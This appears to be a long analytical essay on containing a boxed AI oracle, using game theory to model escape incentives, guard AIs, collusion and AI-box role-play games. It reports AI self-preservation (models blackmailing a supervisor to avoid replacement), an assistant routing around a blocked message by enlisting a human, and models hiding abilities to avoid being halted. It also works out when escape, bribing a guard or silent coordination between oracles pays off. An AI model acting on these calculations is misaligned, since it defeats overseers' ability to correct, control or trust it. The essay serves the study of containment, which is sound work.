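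The peace in their model is also fragile at first, when trade is worth barely more than a surprise attack. If trade is worth 5,001 and a surprise attack 5,000, either side does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above about one in a thousand. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, and hope that legal rights would signal people's intention to cooperate.

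They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed for peace to pay off. That holds only if both sides are extremely patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of trades worth 3 each totals only 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so no number of trades would make peace pay off. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. These numbers are illustrative, but the same problem arises whenever each trade is small compared with what a side could gain by attacking.

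Trade also requires people to have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if the AI is better than them at everything. A lawyer who is good at tax returns may still hire an accountant so that she can spend the time in court, where she earns more. An AI short of computer chips might pay people for work that would otherwise tie up its chips. Salib and Goldstein concede that this fails if the AI is short of something people also need, such as energy.

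Mohseni (2026) objects in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that people must add at least as much as they need, not just something. Suppose people need 30 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, but their cooperation accounts for only 20 percent of what the AI can produce. An AI that didn't care about them would then do better without them than by giving them 30 percent. As the AI comes to depend on people less, the gains from trade shrink towards zero. Laws could still protect people, but somebody would have to enforce those laws against the AI.

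A boxed oracle also can't easily check that people have kept their side of a bargain made through the cable. If they give it computing power as their part of the deal, it gets better at finding flaws. Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. They note that a series of short-term deals can sometimes avoid it.

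Salib and Goldstein expect rights to matter only for moderately powerful AIs. People can control weaker AIs without granting them rights, and an AI that could overpower everyone with little loss to itself would have no need to trade. A boxed superintelligence might be controllable until it escaped and overwhelmingly powerful soon afterwards, so it might spend hardly any time at the level of power where trade would restrain it.

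### What Saklakov's theorem about peace assumes

Saklakov also predicts conflict, but in his game people prefer peace. They choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. People do best if they trust the AI and it cooperates, because they keep its services, and worst if they trust it and it fights.

His theorem is that no stable peace exists if the AI expects to gain at least as much as it would lose by trying to take control. An AI that stood to gain would attack people who trusted it. People would foresee this and shut it down first, and an AI that expected a shutdown would have no reason to cooperate. Peace can be stable if the AI expects to lose more than it would gain.

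The theorem is slightly overstated for the case where the AI is exactly indifferent. Neither side then gains by abandoning peace alone, so peace is still an equilibrium, though a precarious one. Peace also isn't guaranteed when the AI would be worse off fighting, because people who wrongly expected an attack would still shut it down. Saklakov similarly says in his conclusion that people need to be able to see that an AI is aligned.

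The assumption that escape always succeeds matters more. In his main example, with a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, a certain escape is worth 99 to the AI, which is 48.75 more than staying, so the theorem rules out peace. But if the flaw works only 20 percent of the time and failure means permanent shutdown, trying to escape is worth 0.2 × 99 = 19.8, less than the 50.25 from staying, and the theorem allows peace.

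Saklakov also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, but that risk depends on whether people trust the AI or plan to strike first. The AI's incentive to fight therefore depends partly on what it expects people to do. Saklakov does note that an AI would have more reason to fight if it expected an imminent attack.

### The same box can be calm or hostile

Suppose the oracle has the same discount factor of 0.99 and the same flaw, which works 20 percent of the time and has no other cost. Only its estimate of the risk of shutdown changes:

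| Expected risk of shutdown per step | Value of staying | Value of trying | What the oracle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.25 | 19.8 | Stays |
| 5% | 16.8 | 19.8 | Tries to escape |

The oracle has a reason to try to escape if it expects a risk of shutdown above about 4.1 percent. With the same goals and the same room, either staying or trying to escape can become self-sustaining. If the guard shuts the oracle down only on strong evidence, the oracle may expect a 1 percent risk and stay. The guard then sees no attempts and has no reason to become stricter. But a guard that expects attempts has a reason to act on weaker evidence, which could raise the risk to 5 percent. The oracle then has a reason to try to escape, and an attempt would confirm the guard's fears.

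A single scare has less effect than a strict policy. Suppose the oracle expects a 1 percent risk of deletion at each step, but hears that the guard may delete it right after its current answer. It would stay in the box unless it thought the rumour was more than about 62 percent likely to be true. A standing risk of 5 percent is more dangerous because the oracle faces it at every step.

A stricter guard doesn't always make an escape attempt more likely. With a 5 percent risk of shutdown, the oracle tries to escape only if its chance of success is above about 17 percent. If the stricter guard also made the flaw harder to exploit, cutting the oracle's chance of success from 20 percent to 15, an attempt would be worth 14.85 and the oracle would stay. So repairing flaws is a safer response to suspicion than deleting oracles more readily.

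Trade could also help here. If payments doubled the value the oracle got from each step in the room, without helping it escape, staying would be worth 33.6 even at a 5 percent risk. Salib and Goldstein's proposal may therefore work better by making staying attractive than by matching the value of a successful attack.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

If fighting destroys something both sides value, there should be a deal that both prefer to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model from the study of war to examine what could prevent such a deal. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the disputed resources, and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning the rest. Each side expects to get 40 percent of the resources by fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so both would accept an even split.

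The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the oracle thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, it expects to get 56 percent of the resources by fighting. If the guard thinks its own chance is 60 percent, it expects 48 percent. These shares add up to 104 percent, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely between people and AIs because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war like this before, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

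A box makes honest bargaining even harder because the oracle can't prove it has found a flaw without showing the guard what to repair. The guard has the same problem with a hidden alarm, which it would have to reveal to prove it exists. Keeping the alarm secret makes the guard harder to simulate, but also makes the oracle more likely to overestimate its chances.

The two sides might also agree on the odds but not trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein's main example is a shift in power. If people expect an AI to become much stronger, they can expect it to demand better terms later, which gives them a reason to fight while they can still win. He notes that Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift. Sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave no time to adjust the terms gradually.

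An agreement about an off switch would shift power between people and the oracle. An oracle that let people install a reliable switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who agreed to go without one. Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions is unusually difficult. The two sides could settle a dispute over computing time by splitting the hours, but an off switch can't usefully be divided.

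Even after a clash begins, both sides may want to limit it. Schelling observed that countries at war often stop at obvious limits, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, without discussing them. Goldstein worries that people and AIs would lack such limits, because an AI may have no territory or civilians to spare in return. The sealed room may have no obvious stopping point between withholding one answer and deleting the oracle. Operators could create stopping points by publishing in advance how they would respond to each kind of breach. Goldstein mentions a similar idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed "price lists" for military actions.

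This analysis, like Salib and Goldstein's article, covers AIs roughly as powerful as humans, so it probably applies to a superintelligent oracle only while the box limits what the oracle can do.

### When people would halt a growing AI

A guard might act even if it didn't expect an escape attempt soon. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the development of a more capable and independent AI and keep their present arrangement with AI. They halt if they expect the next arrangement to leave them worse off. Halting is more likely if the AI will depend on them less, they have more to lose in a dispute with it, or it will bargain more effectively.

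This can waste a lot. Suppose people now get 60 and the AI gets 40. Growth would raise the total to 200, but people expect to end up with only 50, so they halt it. Both sides would have preferred growth with 80 for people and 120 for the AI. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but people would have to enforce it when the AI might be able to outwit them. Mohseni therefore recommends making such arrangements while people can still halt growth.

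The prospect of being halted also gives the AI a reason to hide its abilities. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, but such AIs are rare enough that people let an AI continue when they can't tell. If continuing is worth 50 to the AI and tests detect concealment 20 percent of the time, hiding has an expected value of 40, so it is worthwhile if its downsides amount to less than that. This is true for any AI that values continuing, whether its goals are good or bad, so concealment isn't evidence of hostile intentions, though a nervous guard could easily take it for that.

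A rule that halts an oracle based on its capability alone could produce the behaviour the guard most fears. An oracle that meant no harm might deliberately give weaker answers to avoid being halted, and a guard that found out would have good reason to trust it less. Mohseni advises against such a rule.

### What if the guard can simply cut the power?

In all these models, each side can hurt the other. But in the sealed room, the technician can cut the power, while the oracle can only send text. If the technician loses little by cutting the power, it seems that there would be no conflict, because the technician could just turn the oracle off. Salib and Goldstein accept this for AIs that people can reliably control, and point out that people could turn off OpenAI's GPT-4 instantly.

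The last step of the argument, in which both sides arm, faces a serious objection. An oracle can't take part in an arms race if the guard switches it off before it can respond. But an easy way to switch it off helps only if the guard acts in time, and the guard may not know when that is, because an oracle that has found a flaw has every reason to behave normally until it exploits the flaw.

If operators would lose little by switching the oracle off, they also have reason to do so on weaker evidence that it will try to escape. Suppose they would lose 1 unit of value by switching it off and 1,000 if it escaped, and an attempt would succeed 20 percent of the time. Their average loss from an attempt would be 200 units, so they should switch the oracle off whenever they think an attempt is more than 0.5 percent likely. If the oracle were so easy to replace that they would lose only 0.1 units by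 switching it off, the threshold would fall to 0.05 percent. An oracle that understood this would expect a high risk of shutdown and might try to escape even if its chance of success were poor.

A boxed oracle would have few ways to arm itself, but it could hide its abilities, wait for a flaw in the box that was easier to exploit, or make its answers so useful that nobody wanted to lose them. None of this would look like a fight, and making itself useful would be hard to tell apart from doing its job. It would also make the oracle harder to switch off, because a shutdown would harm any hospital or company that relied on it.

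Operators could reduce the oracle's motive to escape by making shutdown temporary. In the example with a 5 percent risk per step, staying was worth 16.8 because shutdown was permanent. If the operators instead paused the oracle for ten steps and then restarted it, staying would be worth about 68, far more than the 19.8 it could expect from trying to escape. The oracle would stay even if it thought the chance of being restarted after each pause was only about 20 percent.

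Frequent pauses would weaken this effect. If the guard paused the oracle after half of its steps, staying would be worth only about 17 even if a restart were certain, so the oracle would try to escape. The operators would also have to keep their promise to restart the oracle when they were most worried about it and most wanted to leave it off.

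## A second AI as guard: arms race, stable balance or collusion

Human guards are slow, and an oracle may be able to persuade them to let it out. An oracle as fast as the prisoner in Vinge's comparison could do a great deal before a technician reached the switch. Good character isn't much protection either, because an oracle could offer an altruistic gatekeeper a world without poverty, war or disease, as Armstrong points out in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

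A containment AI could react as fast as the oracle and might have no interest in such offers, but a timer that cuts the power after every answer is also fast and can't be persuaded. Operators need an AI only for the part of guarding that takes judgement, which is also the part that takes the most intelligence. For example, the AI would have to decide whether the oracle chose one of the forty compounds because it works or because of what people will do when they read the answer.

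Depending on their goals and resources, the two AIs could enter an arms race, settle into a stable balance, or cooperate against the people who run them.

### Who guards the guard?

A guard that can foresee what a superintelligence will do may be nearly superintelligent itself, and people would then have the same reasons to distrust it. They could add another guard to watch the first, but they would have the same problem with the new one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a core research gap, because nobody has verified that the AIs overseeing other AIs are aligned. It adds that AI developers are making the problem worse by increasingly using AI in their own research, including safety oversight.

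*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that the regress of supervisors never ends, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI too. The theorems that rule out a perfect check of the first AI therefore also rule out a perfect check of its supervisor. This extends the argument from the halting problem and has the same limits, since a guard only has to check one particular oracle and can refuse whatever it can't verify.

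Gumbau Mezquita's results also leave an exception for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Operators could freeze both the oracle and its guard so that one safety check would stay valid. He counts a frozen system as narrow, not general, but a frozen oracle could still answer very hard questions. A larger difficulty is that checking even a frozen system can take impractically long.

The guard also may not need to be as capable as the oracle. The writer A. Nobody assumes that an AI built to destroy other AIs would have to be the most advanced of them, because a weaker one couldn't reliably eliminate a stronger one. That may be true of unconfined AIs, but in the sealed room the guard controls the power supply, and the operators can give the guard the larger computer.

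Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether a chain of guards could oversee an AI much stronger than the first guard. A trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check an even stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The chain works only if every check succeeds, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

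Suppose the oracle is 800 points ahead of the strongest AI that people trust, and guarding is enough easier than escaping to be worth 400 points to the guard. Their formula then gives these results:

| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Chance each link holds | Chance the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

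A chain of four links holds more often than a chain of one or eight, but it still fails two times in three. Extra guards can help only where guarding is easier than escaping. If it were no easier, a second link would lower the chance that the chain holds from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Using the results of language models in four simple games, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain would hold between 9 and 52 percent of the time across a 400-point gap, and less often across a larger one.

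### When an arms race settles down

After the First World War, Lewis Richardson began to describe arms races with equations in which each country arms in response to the other. In a simple version, each side's effort is 1 plus a multiple of the other side's effort. The 1 is the effort each side would make unprovoked.

If both multiples are 0.5 and each side starts with an effort of 1, their efforts rise to 1.5, then 1.75, and level off at 2. If both multiples are 1.2, their efforts rise without ever levelling off, to 2.2, then 3.64, and past 180 by the twentieth round.

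Efforts settle if the product of the two multiples is below 1 and grow without limit otherwise. If a nervous guard has a multiple of 2 and the oracle has a multiple of 0.3, the product is 0.6, so the guard's effort settles at 7.5 and the oracle's at 3.25. If the oracle's multiple doubled to 0.6, the product would be 1.2 and both efforts would keep growing. If the oracle didn't react to the guard at all, there would be no race, however nervous the guard was.

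*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes the same condition as mutual fear being weaker than self-restraint. It also proves that slow reactions can destabilize an otherwise stable balance. With multiples of 0.5, and each side's effort lapsing at a rate of 1 per month, the balance remains stable for delays of up to about 32 days. With a longer delay, each side's effort swings further and further above and below its balanced level.

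The result depends on each side reacting late to its own effort as well as to its rival's. If each side always knows its own current effort, the same balance stays stable however late each side reacts to its rival's. Two AIs would probably know their own current effort, but a committee that sets the guard's budget from last month's reports might not.

Richardson thought people were guided by "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". A superintelligent oracle would presumably look ahead instead of reacting in fixed proportion to what the other side does. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much to invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens its attacks and makes existing defences less effective. A larger defence gives the attacker more to wear down, so the defender's investment can give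 the attacker a reason to invest too.

Suppose an attack has an even chance of success before either side invests, and that the attacker's investment doubles the strength of its attacks and halves the effect of the defences. Bono's formula then gives the following chances of success, where the strength of the defence is the amount it adds to an initial resistance of 1:

| Strength of defence | Without the attacker's investment | With it | Gain to the attacker |
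|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 3 | 20% | 44% | 24 points |
| 30 | 3% | 11% | 8 points |

A moderate defence makes investing more attractive to the attacker, and a heavy one makes it less so. If this carries over to a box, a few precautions may provoke more effort to escape than they prevent, while many may discourage it. Bono also shows that the race settles at a single outcome under certain conditions, including that attackers can't wear down defences too quickly. Neither side then wants to change its investment, but breaches can still happen, and an 11 percent chance of one may be tolerable in a company's network but probably isn't with a superintelligence.

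### What would decide the race in a sealed room

The operators' main advantage is that they own the oracle's computer. If both multiples are 1.2 but the oracle's hardware limits its effort to 5, the guard's effort stops rising at 7, ending the race. The oracle can still divert effort from answering questions to studying its box, but only up to the limit. The operators are likely to raise the limit, though, because a more powerful oracle gives better answers.

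They also move first, since they can build the box and train the guard before they switch the oracle on. In Richardson's equations, a head start doesn't affect the long-run outcome. But it can be decisive in models where crossing a threshold changes the whole situation, as an escape would. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a model of this kind for attackers and defenders. A boundary separates the starting positions that lead to containment from those that lead to a runaway race, so two boxes could have opposite outcomes even if they differ only in the size of the guard's head start.

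The effort needed to close a flaw compared with finding one matters too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for all of them. It cites a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

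For example, suppose a box has ten flaws. The guard searches first and repairs every flaw it finds, and then the oracle searches. Each side has the same independent chance of finding each flaw.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance the oracle finds one the guard missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The danger is greatest when both sides are moderately good at finding flaws. If both search poorly, the oracle seldom finds any, and if both search very well, the guard has already repaired the flaws the oracle finds. This favours a guard about as capable as the oracle, but if the oracle finds 99 percent of flaws and the guard only 90 percent, the oracle has a 65 percent chance of finding a way out. The real figure might be lower, since a flaw the guard misses is probably hard for the oracle to find too.

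### Asking several oracles the same question

Operators could avoid some of this race by using oracles to check one another. Armstrong, for example, proposes comparing the answers of several oracles that can't communicate. He thinks this works best if they have different motives and don't know one another's. Restricting the information they receive would help prevent them from learning those motives.

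Suppose two oracles both lie about which of 40 compounds is best, and each picks one of the 39 wrong answers at random. Their answers would match one time in 39. With three oracles, all the answers would match about one time in 1,500. An oracle that loses everything when the answers disagree would therefore lie only if it valued a successful lie at least 39 times as much as telling the truth, even if it were sure that the other oracle was lying too.

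Oracles wouldn't pick at random, though. If both would benefit from people building more computers, both might name the compound that takes the most computing power to develop. Comparison also fails for yes-or-no questions, because there is only one wrong answer, so two oracles that both lie will agree. Limiting an oracle to very short answers makes it less able to persuade anyone, but also makes lies easier to coordinate.

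An honest oracle can disagree with the others because they are wrong. If operators delete whichever oracle is in the minority, every oracle has a reason to give the answer it expects from the others, whether or not it is true. The oracles have less reason to conform if the operators withhold the answer until somebody can test it.

### An oracle that wants to stop other AIs

Another way to reach a balance would be to give an oracle a goal that makes it side with its operators. One proposal is an oracle whose main aim is to prevent another AI from taking over. It would have to prefer people staying in charge to a rival AI taking control, and be unwilling to take large risks to gain power for itself, but it would not need to share human values in general. Its operators could expect useful advice about defending against other systems, but they would still need a box, because the oracle might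 manipulate them when it had little to lose by doing so.

Such an oracle might think it could do its job better from outside. Suppose it expects a 90 percent chance that people stay in charge if it remains in its box and advises them, and a 95 percent chance if it gets out. If it tries and fails, its operators delete it, and without its advice the chance falls to 70 percent. The oracle should try only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. If people would do almost as well without it, at 88 percent, that threshold drops to about 29 percent. An oracle whose advice matters more has more to lose by getting caught, so it needs a better chance of success before trying.

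An essay by A. Nobody argues that an AI built only to eliminate rival AIs would eventually turn on people, because people can always build another rival. The essay treats this as inevitable, but the AI could instead persuade people to stop building rivals or help them enforce a ban. Still, the risk is a good reason to make the AI's goal "people stay in charge" rather than just "no other AI takes over". The proposal's advocates hope to find an easily measured quantity that is high when people are in charge and low when an AI has taken over, but they haven't yet said what it would be.

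### When the guard would gain by siding with the oracle

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as cooperation between AIs in settings where people want them to compete. It notes that a growing number of AI safety proposals depend on several AIs, and collusion could defeat these proposals. In the sealed room, the guard reads everything the oracle writes, so the two AIs that people want to keep apart are in constant contact.

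A selfish guard could be open to a bribe. Suppose it is as patient as the oracle in the examples based on Saklakov's model, and the oracle promises it a permanent supply of the reward it now earns by working. The calculation is then the same as for an escape. If the guard faces a 1 percent risk per step that its operators will replace it, it gains by accepting only if it thinks the chance of receiving the promised reward is above 51 percent. At a risk of 0.1 percent, that threshold is 92 percent. Operators who are more likely to replace their guard therefore make it easier to bribe.

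The oracle would also have trouble making the promise believable, because it would no longer need the guard once it was free. This commitment problem protects the operators, but it disappears if the two AIs have the same goal, because the guard then wouldn't need a reward to help.

Two AIs from the same developer are quite likely to have identical goals. Hammond and colleagues observe that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the enormous cost of training one model over millions of copies. The cheapest guard for an oracle may therefore be another copy of it. Whether two copies would side with each other depends on whether each wants something for itself. If both want cancer cured, either can pursue that goal for both. But if each wants a high score for itself, they compete, like two people who want the same job.

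A guard that wanted to keep running would also have a reason to preserve the oracle if operators would switch the guard off once the oracle was gone. It would be less likely than people to strike the oracle pre-emptively, but it would have a reason to overlook evidence that might lead to its own shutdown.

### Cooperating without communicating

Cutting all communication between two AIs may not prevent collusion. *Acausal Trade*, an online reference entry, describes how two agents could each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if neither can affect the other.

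The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two identical programs each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A program that considers only the consequences its choice can cause will always betray, because it can't affect the other program's choice. But a program that expects its twin to reason exactly as it does may conclude that they will either both get 3 or both get 1, and so cooperate. The programs needn't be identical. With these payoffs, a program that reasons this way cooperates whenever it thinks the other is more than about 71 percent likely to make the same choice.

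In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong applies this to his own designs. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it has no reason to manipulate readers for its own benefit. But two such oracles could help each other. Each would write an answer that led its readers to build an uncontrolled AI, which would then give the other oracle the highest possible score.

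Suppose separate random devices hide 1 percent of each oracle's answers. The first oracle is rewarded only when its answer is hidden. In 99 percent of those cases, people would still read the second oracle's answer, and the exchange would benefit the first oracle. The first oracle would also give up very little, because its own manipulative answer has an effect only when people read it, and it gets no reward then anyway. The operators could make the exchange worthless by using one random device that hides either both answers or neither, but not if the other oracle belongs to somebody else.

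In Armstrong's account, oracles could do this only if they knew about each other, predicted each other well, and reasoned in the way that makes such exchanges possible. A commenter on his post suggests that something similar could happen even if the oracles had no goals. Each of two oracles might predict that the other's forecast will lead people to build a harmful AI. If that AI would make both forecasts come true, both are accurate.

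Armstrong's remedy is to change how an oracle decides. The oracle first assumes that it will give a fixed default answer, such as a blank page, and that any copy of its reasoning will do the same. It works out what everyone else would do in that case, treats this as settled, and picks the best answer for itself. Another oracle that understood this would know that it couldn't get a favour in return for a manipulative answer, so it would answer honestly, and the first oracle's best response would then be honest too.

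The remedy has gaps. The other oracle could pretend that it would give the manipulative answer whatever happened, and the first would have to recognise the bluff. An oracle that reasoned this way would also turn down exchanges that would benefit it, so it would have a reason to replace itself with one that didn't. The remedy doesn't work for low-bandwidth oracles that answer one after another and see each other's answers, because the first can set up an opportunity for the second. Having them answer at the same time helps.

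### Can designers make collusion hard?

Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that designers can readily prevent collusion between superintelligent oracles. Collusion is easier when there are few AIs, when they are alike, can communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly, and when all of them know this. It is also easier if it can succeed without everyone taking part. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and Drexler thinks they often have practical reasons to do so anyway. For example, a developer who wants reliable answers will use several different systems to propose them and several others to look for mistakes.

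If any one critic can expose a lie, the lie survives only if every critic colludes. If twenty critics each have an independent 50 percent chance of colluding, all of them would collude about one time in a million. At 90 percent each, they would all collude about 12 percent of the time. But twenty copies of one model may all make the same choice, in which case the chance that they all collude stays at 90 percent.

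Yudkowsky has objected that if twenty entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it takes some hubris to think that people can prevent it. The AIs might predict each other well enough to cooperate, while people couldn't predict them well enough to join in. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, not a general appeal to how smart the systems are. He also rejects the picture of twenty minds, because a system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without having ambitions beyond it.

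Drexler seems right about oracles that keep no memory, answer one question each and know little about the others. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for AIs that have lasting goals and know they are part of such an arrangement. A single containment AI watching a single oracle is close to the worst case on Drexler's list, because there are only two of them, they interact every day, and one reads all the other's messages. If they are copies of one model, they are also as alike as possible.

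However, adding guards also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each guard wrongly raises the alarm in 0.1 percent of sessions, independently of the others, and any alarm leads to permanent shutdown. With one guard, a patient oracle in Saklakov's model would try to escape only if it had at least a 92 percent chance of success. With twenty guards, its risk of being shut down by mistake rises to about 2 percent per session, and it would try with a 34 percent chance of success. So the arrangement that best prevents collusion could bring back the motive for an arms race. Operators can avoid most of this problem by letting any guard block an answer but requiring much stronger evidence to delete the oracle.

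### Boxes that other developers don't build

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, has pointed out that even a perfect box contains only the AI inside it, so other developers can still release unboxed systems. He complained that papers on oracles tend to discuss only whether containment would work, which leaves the impression that containment would be enough for safety.

Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40 percent. If one of them builds a perfect box, that chance falls only to 37 percent.

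One reply to Sotala was that serious researchers on oracles already know this, and that the real question is whether a group with the world's only oracle could use it to make everyone safer before anybody else built one. If so, even a box that held for only six months would be worthwhile. Drexler suggests using such systems to plan and build defences before more dangerous AIs arrive. But the operators would then have to go beyond safe questions about tumours and ask about security and strategy, where bad advice does the most damage and is hardest to check.

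Competition also affects the balance between the oracle and its guard. An operator who fears falling behind has a reason to give the oracle more computing power, accept longer answers and spend less time checking them, which removes much of the guard's advantage. The oracle may also expect its operators to replace it as soon as a rival releases something better, so it would estimate a higher risk of shutdown even if its guard never suspected it.

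## Experiments with human gatekeepers and with language models threatened with shutdown

Nobody can yet test a boxed superintelligence, but people have role-played the AI and its gatekeeper. Researchers have also told language models that they were about to be shut down and recorded how they reacted. In other experiments, researchers gave models a say in whether other models get shut down, which is close to the job of a containment AI.

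### Two hours as a gatekeeper

In the AI-box game that Yudkowsky invented, one person plays a boxed AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper types a phrase that releases it, and the gatekeeper wins by holding out for two hours. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper has to keep talking the whole time, and the AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, though it can threaten the gatekeeper within the story. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the phrase.

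Yudkowsky played the role of the AI in five games and was released in three. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he won his first two games, in 2002, when the gatekeepers had no money at stake. In three later games his opponents bet up to $5,000 against him, and he lost two. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he calls the experiment "the least impossible impossibility that I have ever accomplished". Justin Corwin ran another 26 games with no time limit. LessWrong records only that gatekeepers released both men in many games but not all.

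Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Tuxedage later lost two games as the AI, against gatekeepers who had bid for the chance to play. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and produced about 13,000 words. The gatekeeper in that game paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if the AI had won.

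Five games are too few to estimate how often Yudkowsky would win. He won three, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 95 percent for his true win rate. The evidence that money made his gatekeepers more stubborn is also weak. If the stakes made no difference, three wins spread at random over the five games would include both games without stakes 30 percent of the time.

The way gatekeepers were recruited makes the results harder to interpret. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers approached him, while Corwin sought out his own. A volunteer may be unusually confident of holding out, or may be curious how the AI player wins and not mind losing. These motives matter a lot because releasing the AI in the game harms nobody.

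Players usually keep their conversations secret, and Yudkowsky has never published his. AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists one game with a public log, but it was between two other players, so it can't show how Yudkowsky won. He might have found an argument that would also work on a real gatekeeper. Or he might have argued that letting the AI out in the game would help persuade the public to take AI risk seriously, which would be a good reason to concede the game but not to release a real AI.

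The games are evidence against the claim that a gatekeeper can always just say no. Some gatekeepers chose to release the AI player even though they could have won by refusing for two hours. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, could keep talking for months, and might have a real cure to offer. But a real gatekeeper would have far more to fear than losing a bet.

The games also let the AI player send a lot of text. If the AI player wrote half of Tuxedage's 13,000 words, that is about 39,000 characters. An oracle that could reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need to answer almost 200,000 questions to send that much text. Armstrong's narrow cable therefore removes most of what the AI player relied on, though an oracle could still influence people through its choice of answers.

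### An AI that needs a person's help

In a simulation described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It complained to managers, who said they were satisfied with the result. After the company published it anyway, Claude tried to alert outside reviewers, but the system blocked its message.

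The assistant then turned to a nervous junior researcher. It gave her the evidence, told her what a person could do that it couldn't, and helped her write a question for researchers at other companies. She posted it. The assistant also told her several times that she didn't have to act. The designers had forbidden the simulated colleagues to suggest contacting outsiders, so the idea came from the assistant.

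A boxed oracle would be in much the same position, because it couldn't get out by itself but a person could let it out. Many people would support the assistant's cause, and a gatekeeper is probably easier to win over when the AI seems to be right. But another AI played the researcher, so we can learn little from the case about how a frightened employee would respond.

Lynch and colleagues could not reliably count how often models coached people like this, but they did count how often a model itself sent confidential information outside the company. They tested thirteen models in 20 runs each. This happened in 9 of the 260 runs, and six of the models never did it. Twenty runs are too few to show that a model never would, because even with no cases the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

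### Blackmail to prevent a replacement

The best-known test of a threatened AI comes from Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which language models worked at fictional companies as agents, meaning they could take actions such as sending email without asking a person first. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude 4 could work out from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

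Anthropic tested 16 models. As Willison, a software developer who wrote about the study, notes, models from every developer sometimes did harmful things when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of them:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
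| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

A harsher version gave models the chance to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

In Saklakov's model, a patient agent that valued continuing to run would choose blackmail here. Shutdown is almost certain, so the agent has little to lose, and an attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about 1 percent. But the test can't distinguish this calculation from a simpler process. A language model has learned from a great many stories, and it may resort to blackmail because an affair and a 5 p.m. deadline in the same inbox suggest a blackmail story.

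Anthropic also tried removing the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, by giving the model no explicit goal and having its replacement share the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement would really have the same priorities, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a wish to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

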